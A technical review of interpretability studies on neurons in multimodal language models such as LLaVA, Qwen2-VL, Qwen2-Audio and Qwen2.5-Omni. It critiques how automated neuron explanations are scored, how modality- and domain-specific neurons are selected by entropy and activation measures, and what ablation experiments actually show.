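1. Take the neuron's 20 strongest pairs, and give GPT-4o those ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. For pictures, GPT-4o gets a version in which patches are more transparent the more active the neuron is on them. For text, it gets a list of words with their activations. GPT-4o then writes one sentence about what the neuron responds to.
2. Take the pairs ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, and predict the neuron's activations on them from the explanation. For pictures, the segmentation program Grounded SAM 2 marks the area that fits the explanation. Patches inside it get a 1 and all others a 0. For text, GPT-4o predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each word.
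3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

Visual neurons are scored only on image tokens and text neurons only on word tokens. A multimodal neuron's score is the average of its image-token and word-token scores. Xu and colleagues used a segmentation program because GPT-4o could not locate things in a picture well enough to predict activations patch by patch.

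They scored 800 randomly chosen neurons of each type, all with a high probability of belonging to it. As a comparison, they had GPT-4o write explanations from five random pairs out of the 23,000 instead of from the neuron's strongest ones:

| Type | Explanation from strongest pairs | Explanation from random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |

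These scores are low. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a linear prediction explains, so 0.160 corresponds to about 2.6 per cent and 0.240 to about 5.8 per cent. The examples that Xu and colleagues show score much higher than average. The train neuron scores 0.74 and 0.67 on two pictures, and a multimodal neuron for aeroplanes and airports scores 0.55 and 0.52.

Low scores are normal for this method. Bau Lab's overview *Automated Interpretability* reports an average of 0.147 for one layer of GPT-2, the text model that Bills and colleagues explained, and adds that scores drop steeply as the explained model grows. LLaVA's scores are therefore no worse than expected, but they are still too low for anyone to treat a typical explanation as a description of what the neuron does.

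### Why a correct explanation can score badly

Part of the problem is the scoring, because a mask of ones and zeros can't predict differences in activation within an object. Suppose a neuron is equally active on six of the 576 patches, all on the shade of a lamp, and inactive elsewhere. If GPT-4o writes "lamps" and the mask covers the whole lamp, which takes up 24 patches, the correlation is only 0.49, although most people would accept the explanation. If GPT-4o writes "furniture" and the mask covers 200 patches, including the lamp, the correlation falls to 0.14, which is close to the average for visual neurons.

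Overly broad explanations would therefore be enough to produce scores like these. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses Bills and colleagues' data, describes this as a known weakness of the method in text models. It also reports that explanations written by people scored poorly there, so a better explainer would probably not fix everything.

Another likely cause is that many neurons have no single meaning to describe. Bau Lab's overview reports that when Bills and colleagues searched for directions that were easy to explain, instead of using single neurons, the average score in the same GPT-2 layer rose from 0.147 to 0.718. If LLaVA's language model is similar, single neurons may be the wrong thing to describe. However, the search optimised for the score, so some improvement was guaranteed.

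For visual neurons, explanations based on the strongest pairs scored 0.160, only 0.020 more than those based on random pairs. The gap for text neurons was 0.091. Random pairs still show GPT-4o some of the neuron's activity, so 0.140 is not what an uninformed guess would score. A better baseline would score each neuron with an explanation written for a different neuron, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) did for GPT-2. Photographs tend to have one main object, often a person, so an explanation such as "people" might score above zero for many visual neurons. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 0.160 is specific to the neuron.

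### What a high score would still leave open

The scores also come only from pairs that activate the neuron strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring explanations and found that using only highly activating inputs is unreliable. Its example is a neuron that responds to cats and dogs. Every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, so "animals" looks like a perfect explanation unless the test also includes animals that don't activate it, such as bears and flamingos. Correlation passed the paper's checks, but not when it was calculated on a biased mixture of top and random samples.

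Xu and colleagues' version is somewhat better than this suggests, because they calculate the correlation over a picture's tokens, and most of those are usually inactive. The explanation "furniture" scores lower if the picture also contains a desk. But if the picture contains only a train, "vehicles" and "trains" score the same. And if the lamp neuron is also moderately active on umbrellas in thousands of other photographs, the score would not reflect it.

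For text, GPT-4o both writes the explanation and predicts the activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) warns against using one model for both, since it can misunderstand a concept the same way twice and the explanation will still get a high score. The method for images avoids this problem by using Grounded SAM 2. Some of the gap between the scores for visual neurons (0.160) and text neurons (0.240) may come from the different methods, so the scores do not show that text neurons are easier to explain.

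Even a very high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 explanations of GPT-2 neurons, all with scores of at least 0.8. The explanations still had high error rates on new sentences, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect that the explanations implied. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons had scores that high.

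### Pruning the unknown neurons

In their one experiment that changed the model, Xu and colleagues pruned (permanently switched off) the neurons with the highest probability of being unknown, and compared this with pruning the same number of random neurons. They tested the model on 1,000 questions about COCO pictures and used GPT-4 to judge the answers.

| Minimum probability of "unknown" | Neurons pruned (%) | Accuracy without unknown neurons (%) | Accuracy without random neurons (%) |
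|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing pruned) | 0 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| 0.7 | 10.2 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| 0.6 | 14.6 | 58.9 | 54.3 |

Removing unknown neurons does less harm at every level. The gap at 3.2 per cent is 1.2 points, or 12 questions out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The gaps of 3.6 to 4.6 points at the higher levels are more convincing, but the four rows are not independent tests because each larger set of unknown neurons contains the smaller ones.

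The random control also has a weakness, because its result may depend heavily on which neurons are drawn. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* reports that switching off as few as four neurons can make LLaVA-1.5 7B collapse. A random 14.6 per cent of all neurons has a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of any given four. If losing even one of them does damage, an average over many random sets would be much more reliable than a single set.

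The unknown neurons are evidently not useless either, since switching off the largest set of them lowers accuracy by 6.7 points. This drop fits poorly with the neurons being redundant and better with their being active on few tokens. Switching off a neuron that is active on few tokens changes the model's computation at only a few positions, so it should do less harm than switching off an average neuron. A control set of equally active neurons would show whether anything else about the unknown neurons matters.

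Xu and colleagues labeled neurons as visual, text or multimodal based only on when the neurons are active. They did not prune any of these types, so the labels don't show whether LLaVA needs its visual neurons to answer questions about pictures.

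## Switching off two per cent of neurons chosen by modality

A few months before Xu and colleagues sorted LLaVA's neurons, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) tried switching off neurons chosen by modality in their paper *MINER*. They chose 2 per cent of the language model's neurons by how strongly they respond to each kind of input, set their activations to zero and measured what the model could no longer do. They tested Qwen2-VL, which takes text, images and video, and Qwen2-Audio, which takes text and sound.

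### From tokens to a list of neurons

The method has four stages:

1. Label every input token by modality: text, image, video, audio or "special". Special tokens are separators and placeholders that the model's input format adds, for example to mark where an image begins.
2. Give each neuron an importance score for each modality, based on its activations on that modality's tokens.
3. Add up these scores over all samples in the chosen datasets.
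4. Select the neurons with the highest totals.

Huang and colleagues compared four versions of the last stage. Suppose the target is 2,400 neurons in a model with 30 layers and four modalities:

| Strategy | Neurons selected |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 20 for each modality in every layer |
| Fixed per modality | 600 for each modality, from any layer |
| Fixed per layer | 80 in each layer, for any modality |
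| Adaptive | the 2,400 highest scores anywhere |

The final number can be lower, because a neuron may score highly for several modalities and appear on the list more than once. So the method does not require a "modality-specific" neuron to score higher for one modality than for the others. A neuron that is extremely active on every token would rank near the top for images, words and separators, whereas Tang and colleagues' rule for language-specific neurons would exclude it.

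### Five ways to score a neuron

The second stage can use any of five measures, or a weighted sum of them:

- **Probability** is the share of the modality's tokens on which the activation is above zero.
- **Mean** is the average activation.
- **Maximum** is the highest activation.
- **Attn-Q** is an average that gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention from the rest of the input.
- **Attn-K** is an average that gives more weight to tokens that pay more attention to the rest of the input.

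Both attention measures have the form

$$s=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_j w_{ij}h_j,$$

where $T$ is the number of input tokens, $h_j$ is the neuron's activation on token $j$ of the modality, and the weights $w_{ij}$ come from the attention between tokens $i$ and $j$.

Suppose an image has only four tokens. Neuron A has an activation of 1 on all four, and neuron B has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 3. Attention from a later word to the image tokens is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and attention from the image tokens to an earlier word is 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. For simplicity, we'll calculate each attention measure with just one word.

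| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.00 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.75 | A |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 3.00 | B |
| Attn-Q | 1.00 | 1.13 | B |
| Attn-K | 1.00 | 0.59 | A |

Attention values have already been through the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, but the printed formula for the attention measures applies softmax to them again. This flattens the differences between tokens. In the example, the fourth token receives 70 per cent of the later word's attention but gets a weight of only 38 per cent. With 500 image tokens, a token that received all the attention would get a weight of about 0.5 per cent, and every other token 0.2 per cent. Both measures should then be nearly identical to the mean, and in the experiments they were. When Huang and colleagues used each of the three measures alone, the scores after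 ablation never differed by more than 0.01.

The scores were also meant to be independent of how many tokens a modality has, but the maximum isn't, because a neuron has many more chances to reach a high value on a video than on a short question.

### Does information stay within its modality?

Labelling tokens by modality is informative only if image tokens mostly carry information from the image and word tokens mostly carry information from the text, but attention mixes the two. Huang and colleagues assume that most information stays within its own modality's tokens and that only the small part relevant to the question moves to other tokens. For example, a question about a car's licence plate requires information from only a few patches. As evidence, they added up the attention weights in Qwen2-VL on questions about videos and found much more attention within modalities than between them.

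The order of the tokens almost guarantees this result. Suppose 1,000 video tokens come before a question of 20 tokens. The video tokens can't attend to the question, so nearly all their attention stays within the video. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so even if the question's tokens attended only to the video, attention between modalities would be 20 out of a total of 1,020, or about 2 per cent.

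Attention weights are also a poor measure of how much information moves. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, a later model that takes both video and sound. In the 3-billion-parameter version, the last token's attention to the video rises sharply in the final layers, but blocking that attention left accuracy on a video benchmark unchanged at 42.24 per cent. Blocking attention at other depths showed that information from the video and sound moves into the question's tokens in the middle layers, and from there to the last token.

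This transfer can happen in very few layers. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) replaced the image tokens' internal vectors with those from another picture at each depth and measured how much of the picture's effect on the answer had already reached the text tokens. Two layers accounted for 83 per cent of the effect in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 71 per cent in Qwen3.5-4B, while three layers accounted for 72 per cent in LLaVA-1.5 7B.

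Huang and colleagues may well be right that only a little information moves from the picture to the word tokens, but that information determines the answer. Activity on word tokens in later layers may therefore reflect the picture, as with Xu and colleagues' multimodal neurons. The problem is limited because most of the neurons Huang and colleagues selected are in early layers.

### What happened to the scores

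Qwen2-VL's average score fell from 0.56 to 0.24 after the ablation, and Qwen2-Audio's fell from 0.69 to 0.31. These are the largest drops among many selections of neurons. Huang and colleagues repeated the selection with every combination of their datasets, which gave 15 sets of neurons for Qwen2-VL. Its average scores after ablating each set ranged from 0.24 to 0.51, with a mean of 0.40.

The datasets for Qwen2-VL are TextVQA (questions about writing in photographs), COCO captions, MMLU (text-only exam questions) and MSVD-QA (questions about short videos). Some of the results were:

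| Data used for selection | TextVQA | COCO captions, similarity to human ones | MMLU | MSVD-QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| TextVQA | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| COCO | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MMLU and MSVD-QA | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
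| All four | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The average includes two more caption scores, so captions make up half of it. With each benchmark counted once, the average still falls by about half, from 0.63 to 0.31.

The neurons behind the 0.24 were selected using exam questions and videos, but no still images. The selection is also unstable. Switching off neurons selected with MSVD-QA alone lowers the average to 0.25, but adding COCO to the selection data brings it back up to 0.50. Huang and colleagues suggest that COCO's fixed prompt leads to a poor selection of text neurons. However, they judge a selection by how much switching it off lowers performance, which measures the neurons' importance rather than their modality.

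For Qwen2-Audio, they used MMLU, LibriSpeech (recordings of speech to transcribe) and VocalSound (coughs, laughter and similar sounds to identify):

| Data used for selection | MMLU | LibriSpeech | VocalSound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| MMLU | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| LibriSpeech | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| VocalSound | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
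| All three | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The largest drop again comes from data without the modality of interest, since MMLU contains no audio.

The choice of measure and strategy matters as much as the data. The next table gives scores after ablation in Qwen2-VL. They appear to be TextVQA accuracy, because the random controls match the unablated model's 0.90.

| Measure | Uniform | Fixed per layer | Fixed per modality | Adaptive | Random neurons |
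|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Maximum | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mean and maximum equally | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| All five equally | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Huang and colleagues tested 40 combinations of measure and strategy, and 37 of them left a score of 0.80 or higher. One combination using the adaptive strategy left a score of only 0.17. With the same strategy, the mean alone gives 0.89 and the maximum alone gives 0.85. A gap this large looks more like the loss of a few critical neurons than the loss of a modality.

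### Tentacles and telomeres

Huang and colleagues also mapped Qwen2-Audio's internal vectors for VocalSound in two dimensions using t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar vectors close together. In deeper layers, some of the audio vectors stretch out towards the text vectors. They call this "semantic probing" and interpret it as the model aligning key parts of the audio with text, rather than all of it. The text vectors begin as round clusters and become long strips with the special tokens at their ends, a pattern they call "semantic telomeres", after the caps at the ends of chromosomes.

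They say the causes are unknown. One possible explanation for the strips is that VocalSound's instructions are the same for every recording. A round cluster could then be a single prompt word repeated across samples, and a strip could be a word that follows the audio, whose copies become less alike as information from different recordings reaches them. t-SNE can distort shapes and distances, so these maps are at most a reason to look further.

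### Specialised or just important?

If a model has specialised image neurons, removing them should harm tasks with images but not text-only tasks. Removing text neurons should do the reverse. Huang and colleagues switched off the text, special and image neurons separately and together, but tested the effect only on COCO captions. Captions became worse as they switched off neurons for more modalities, which also meant switching off more neurons.

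The main results allow a rough version of the missing test. In Qwen2-VL, the neurons from MMLU can only be text and special neurons. Removing them lowers MMLU by 0.10, TextVQA by 0.03 and MSVD-QA by 0.01, which suggests some selectivity. But removing the neurons from COCO lowers MMLU by 0.17, more than removing MMLU's own neurons does. (The COCO set includes neurons for the words of the prompt, so it isn't purely an image set.)

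Qwen2-Audio has no such selectivity. Switching off the neurons chosen from LibriSpeech lowers its MMLU score from 0.40 to 0.01. Guessing among four options would give about 0.25, so the model has probably stopped producing valid answers. Switching off the neurons chosen from MMLU damages speech transcription far more than switching off those chosen from LibriSpeech.

This would be expected if the method mostly finds neurons that the model needs for everything. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size, a measure much like Huang and colleagues' mean and maximum. Switching off the top five neurons in the hidden layers made the model collapse, even on text-only input. (The figure of four refers to coordinates of the blocks' output.) The five were the same for all ten object categories, with three in layer 1 and two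 in layer 30. Switching off random neurons had a negligible effect, so these five would pass a comparison with random neurons even though they are not specific to any modality. By contrast, with 17 to 30 per cent of the image encoder's neurons off, LLaVA still wrote fluently but its descriptions no longer matched the pictures.

Two later studies also link large drops in scores to shared neurons. Wang and colleagues, who developed HONES, found that removing neurons shared between several tasks generally has a larger effect than removing task-specific ones. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026), switching off neurons shared by text models and vision-language models reduced every score to zero in three vision-language models, while switching off random sets of the same size did moderate damage.

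Some of the damage may also come from using zero as the replacement value. *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* compared setting the image tokens' vectors to zero once with setting them to zero again after every layer. Zeroing once removes less, yet it left accuracy up to 35 percentage points lower than repeated zeroing, probably because later layers produced abnormal vectors from the zeros. The gap was smaller with every non-zero replacement tested. The experiment changed whole vectors, not neurons, so the evidence is indirect.

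### Testing steering and reliance separately

Lin and colleagues ran a more convincing test on neurons shared by audio and text. To find the neurons for "angry", they averaged each neuron's activation over angry voices and subtracted its average for the other emotions. They did the same with sentences such as "The speaker feels angry", and kept the neurons that ranked near the top for both audio and text. The subtraction removes neurons that are highly active for everything, whereas Huang and colleagues' method keeps them.

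The steering test, in which Lin and colleagues shifted these neurons by amounts measured on text, shows what the neurons can do. In one case, Qwen2.5-Omni reported "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20 per cent without steering and at most 45 per cent with random neurons. To test whether the model relies on the neurons in normal use, Lin and colleagues switched off progressively larger sets. They recorded the size at which accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent and stayed down, both for the task the neurons came from and for the three other tasks:

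| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni, own task / others | Audio Flamingo 3, own task / others | DeSTA2.5-Audio, own task / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 / 36,014 | 984 / 123,275 | 5,973 / 5,973 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 5,862 / 180,203 | 10,336 / 26,763 |
| Speaker's gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 74,073 / 251,664 | 317 / 93,948 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 19,538 / 102,782 | 5,430 / 5,430 |

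In ten of the 12 cases, switching off the neurons selected for a task harms that task most. One of the ten, gender in Audio Flamingo 3, is doubtful because the result held in only 39 per cent of repeated samples of the test data. Lin and colleagues selected the neurons using different recordings from those in this test, and switching off random sets of the same size did much less damage.

Two per cent of Qwen2.5-Omni's neurons would be about 10,600. For each of the four tasks, ablating that many of its neurons impairs performance on that task but not on the others, so ablating this many neurons doesn't have to cause general damage.

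The two tests can give different results. For speaker's gender in DeSTA2.5-Audio, steering the selected neurons worked no better than steering random ones for either label, but switching off 317 neurons impaired the model's performance on the task. A study that used only the steering test would have missed these neurons. Lin and colleagues show that the neurons are specific to an attribute such as emotion, but because all the tasks in the ablation test use audio, they do not test whether the model also needs these neurons to understand text about emotion.

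### Swapping neurons between modalities in newer models

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, came closer to the missing test. In three recent open models, they looked for neurons that are active more often for one emotion than for any other, once with photographs of faces and once with recorded speech. They took 0.5 per cent of the neurons for each emotion, switched them off and tested both modalities. Accuracy on the matching emotion changed as follows, in percentage points:

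| Model | Faces, neurons from faces | Faces, neurons from speech | Speech, neurons from speech | Speech, neurons from faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | −25.8 | −18.1 | −14.9 | −8.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −10.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −10.4 | −7.2 | −11.7 | −7.3 |

Switching off random neurons changed average accuracy by about 1 point at most, and accuracy on the other emotions hardly fell. Switching off neurons chosen using the other modality did 52 to 78 per cent as much damage as switching off those chosen using the same one. The neurons evidently have more to do with the emotion than with the type of input, although the remaining difference suggests some specialisation. MiniCPM's speech results are weak evidence, because it recognised only 27.5 per cent of spoken emotions to begin with and guessing would give 20 per cent.

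Many of these neurons are in the middle and later layers, where the model may already be choosing an answer. There is better evidence of separation nearer the input. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma-3 on five tasks, each with a text and an image version, such as counting objects in a list or a picture. For each version, they looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons and attention heads that preserves most of the model's performance when everything else receives activations from a different prompt. On average, the text and image circuits shared only 18 per cent of their components.

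Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits. The two circuits had almost no components in common at the tokens of the list or picture, and swapping them there greatly reduced performance. They shared only 12 per cent of components at the question's tokens, but swapping them there made little difference. Two sets of neurons can therefore do the same job with little overlap, so finding different neurons for images and text is not enough to show that those neurons have different functions.

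A drop on a text-only task doesn't rule out a visual function either. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the difference between a model's average text vector and its average image vector, rather than individual neurons. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text, this lowered accuracy on following directions described in words by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6. Removing any of 101 random vector directions had a smaller effect. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, accuracy on following directions barely changed, but accuracy on questions about coloured objects fell. Ablations of image neurons should therefore be tested on text tasks with and without spatial or visual content, because exam questions like MMLU's could fail to reveal this kind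 of effect.

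## Neurons selective for medical, satellite, driving and document images

Neurons can also be selective for one kind of image. In *MMNeuron*, Huo and colleagues looked for neurons that are active far more often on one of five kinds of image than on the others. They then switched those neurons off to see whether the model became worse at answering questions about that kind of image.

They studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, without any extra training on special kinds of image. One dataset represents each kind, which they call a domain:

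| Domain | Dataset | Samples | Required answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | VQAv2 | 21,000 | word or phrase | accuracy |
| Medical images, such as CT scans and X-rays | PMC-VQA | 15,000 | letter of an option | accuracy |
| Views from a car | LingoQA | 14,000 | word or phrase | marks from an automatic judge |
| Documents | DocVQA | 10,000 | word or phrase | similarity to the correct text |
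| Satellite and similar images | RS-VQA | 11,000 | word or phrase | accuracy |

The five kinds of image differ a lot before they reach the language model. When Huo and colleagues plotted the vectors from CLIP's image encoder in two dimensions, the datasets formed separate clusters. It is therefore very likely that some neurons later in the model respond to the difference.

### Entropy as a measure of selectivity

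The selection rule comes from Tang and colleagues' work on language-specific neurons, with image domains in place of languages. For each neuron, let $p_i$ be the share of tokens from dataset $i$ on which the neuron is active. Dividing these five numbers by their sum gives shares $q_i$ that add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of the shares:

$$q_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad H=-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i.$$

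Entropy is low when most of a neuron's activity falls in one domain and highest when it is spread evenly. Suppose a neuron is active on 2 per cent of tokens from everyday photographs, 30 per cent from medical images, 3 per cent from driving, 2 per cent from documents and 3 per cent from satellite images. The shares are 0.05, 0.75, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.075, and the entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron equally active in all five domains has an entropy of $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

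Huo and colleagues rank the neurons in each module separately (image encoder, projector or Q-Former, and language model) and select the 1 per cent with the lowest entropy. Neuron A below is the one just described, and the others show what the ranking rewards:

| Neuron | Everyday | Medical | Driving | Documents | Satellite | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
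| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.69 |
| D | 0 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.59 |

Neuron D gets the best possible score, although it is active on only one medical token in a million. Each dataset supplied about 20 million tokens for LLaVA-NeXT, so D would have been active about 20 times. Dividing by the sum removes all information about how active a neuron is, so a few chance activations can look like perfect specialisation. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that inactive neurons "achieve low entropy trivially" and uses a minimum activity level to remove them.

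Tang and colleagues also set such a minimum, at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. Huo and colleagues mention "a predefined threshold" for assigning a selected neuron to a domain, but don't give its value. If that threshold is low, neurons like D would count as domain-specific.

Neuron C scores better than A, even though it responds equally to two domains, because the rule selects neurons active in one or two domains. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) similarly treats a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each if its entropy is low.

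(The entropy formula in *MMNeuron* uses the original probabilities instead of the shares. Taken literally, it would also select neurons that are active on nearly every token in every domain. The surrounding text describes the normalised version, so this is probably a misprint.)

### How many neurons, and where

The number of selected neurons varies a lot between domains:

| Module | Everyday | Medical | Driving | Documents | Satellite |
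|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, image encoder | 65 | 233 | 168 | 409 | 465 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, projector | 8 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 20 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, language model | 683 | 915 | 1,536 | 423 | 2,120 |
| InstructBLIP, image encoder | 94 | 488 | 279 | 916 | 891 |
| InstructBLIP, Q-Former | 39 | 206 | 334 | 175 | 72 |
| InstructBLIP, language model | 410 | 774 | 1,567 | 556 | 1,419 |

The counts for LLaVA-NeXT's language model add up to 5,677, but 1 per cent of its 352,256 neurons is only about 3,520. The average selected neuron is therefore counted in at least 1.6 domains. When Huo and colleagues repeated the selection at 5 per cent, the counts added up to 52,278 for about 17,600 neurons. The average neuron was then "specific" to about three of the five domains, which is too many for the word to be accurate.

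The ranking of domains also depends on the cutoff. In LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder, satellite images have the most domain-specific neurons at a cutoff of 1 per cent, but documents have the most at 5 per cent, with 3,046 neurons compared with 2,527 for satellite images.

Huo and colleagues interpret a large number of domain-specific neurons as a sign that the domain is demanding for the model. The image encoders' small counts for everyday photographs, the most familiar kind of image, fit this interpretation. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 had only 836 neurons specific to English, its dominant language, and far more for every other language they tested. But each count is relative to the other four domains. Adding a second set of medical images would make neuron A look less specialised without changing the neuron itself, because its activity would be split between two medical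 datasets. If it were active on 30 per cent of tokens in both, its entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.20.

### Three stages of processing

In both language models, the number of domain-specific neurons changes direction twice with depth, once in the intermediate layers and once near the output. Huo and colleagues propose three stages to explain this:

1. The early layers continue to bring the projected image features closer to the language model's word space. Many domain-specific neurons take part.
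2. The model turns the features into a more general form, and the number of domain-specific neurons falls sharply.
3. The last layers prepare the output, and neurons specific to the task become more common again.

For further evidence they used the logit lens and calculated the entropy of the next-word probabilities it gives at each layer. Entropy here measures how undecided the prediction is and has nothing to do with domains. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, the averages were:

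| Layer | Image tokens | Word tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.27 | 8.18 |
| 11 | 8.38 | 8.47 |
| 28 | 3.34 | 2.44 |
| 40 | 3.62 | 2.27 |

If these values are in nats, 8.27 corresponds to an even choice among about 3,900 tokens and 3.34 to one among 28. The long flat part and the sharp fall match the first two stages. Huo and colleagues also expect a slight rise at the end, as the model selects its output. In the 13B model, entropy does rise at the end for image tokens, where the model does not have to output anything, but it continues to fall for word tokens.

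The same curve could arise even if the model did not process images in three stages. The lens applies the model's last step to early states it was not designed for, so early predictions are usually vague whatever the input. Huo and colleagues point out that language models trained mainly on English show a similar pattern with text in other languages.

They also found that predictions at image tokens have higher entropy than those at word tokens, and concluded that an image token may be a mixture of several concepts instead of a single word. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that training rewards only predictions of the answer's words, so there is no reason for predictions at image tokens to become sharp.

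A more suggestive example is a satellite picture of New York, for which the candidates at InstructBLIP's second image token included "Hermann" and "Baltimore". Huo and colleagues take these as place names. Neither is New York, and the lens produces five candidates at every layer, so a couple of place names could easily appear by chance. Better evidence would be place names that appeared consistently across many satellite pictures and rarely for other pictures.

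Specialised neurons also appear in different layers in different studies. Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons mainly in the earliest and latest layers of LLaMA-2 70B, with about 7,000 in the second layer and about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found them mostly in the final layers of models trained to follow instructions. Counts of neurons by layer are therefore weak evidence for a general account of how vision-language assistants process images.

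### Scores after switching the neurons off

Huo and colleagues switched off each domain's neurons, in one module at a time and in all modules together, and tested the model on that domain. The table that reports the scores lists satellite images before documents, while their tables of neuron counts and internal changes use the opposite order. The columns below follow the order used so far:

| Neurons switched off | Everyday | Medical | Driving | Documents | Satellite |
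|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, none | 74.9 | 34.4 | 20.6 | 59.2 | 42.5 |
| Image encoder | 75.8 | 34.3 | 24.6 | 58.3 | 42.1 |
| Projector | 74.9 | 34.4 | 24.2 | 59.2 | 42.5 |
| Language model | 75.7 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 59.0 | 41.0 |
| All modules | 73.5 | 34.5 | 24.2 | 57.0 | 38.5 |
| InstructBLIP, none | 66.1 | 28.1 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 34.7 |
| Image encoder | 66.9 | 31.0 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 34.8 |
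| Q-Former | 67.1 | 32.4 | 20.0 | 24.6 | 33.1 |
| Language model | 67.1 | 32.6 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 35.5 |
| All modules | 68.6 | 30.9 | 18.0 | 23.8 | 33.6 |

After ablation, 22 of the 40 scores are higher than the original score, 14 are lower and four are the same. The largest rise is 4.5 points, for medical images in InstructBLIP, and the largest fall is 4.0 points, for satellite images in LLaVA-NeXT. If the models needed these neurons for their domains, one would expect switching them off to lower the scores.

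Some of the tests had little room to show a loss. PMC-VQA's questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. InstructBLIP starts at 28.1 per cent, so it has very little medical ability to lose.

The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT gives somewhat stronger results for satellite images. Its score falls from 54.2 to 48.3 when the language model's satellite neurons are off. Switching off the satellite neurons in all modules does less damage, lowering the score only to 50.2. The driving score falls from 37.2 to 33.5 when the driving neurons in all modules are off, whereas it rose in the 7B model.

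### Scores and internal states that do not match

Huo and colleagues also measured how much each ablation changes the model's last hidden state. If $H_n$ is the normal state and $H_d$ the state with the neurons off, the shift is

$$d=\frac{\lVert H_n-H_d\rVert}{\lVert H_n\rVert}.$$

For comparison, they switched off the same number of random neurons across all modules. The shifts, in per cent, were:

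| Neurons switched off | Everyday | Medical | Driving | Documents | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, random | 8.41 | 18.90 | 16.04 | 21.81 | 32.76 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, image encoder | 17.19 | 30.98 | 35.74 | 46.75 | 49.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, projector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, language model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
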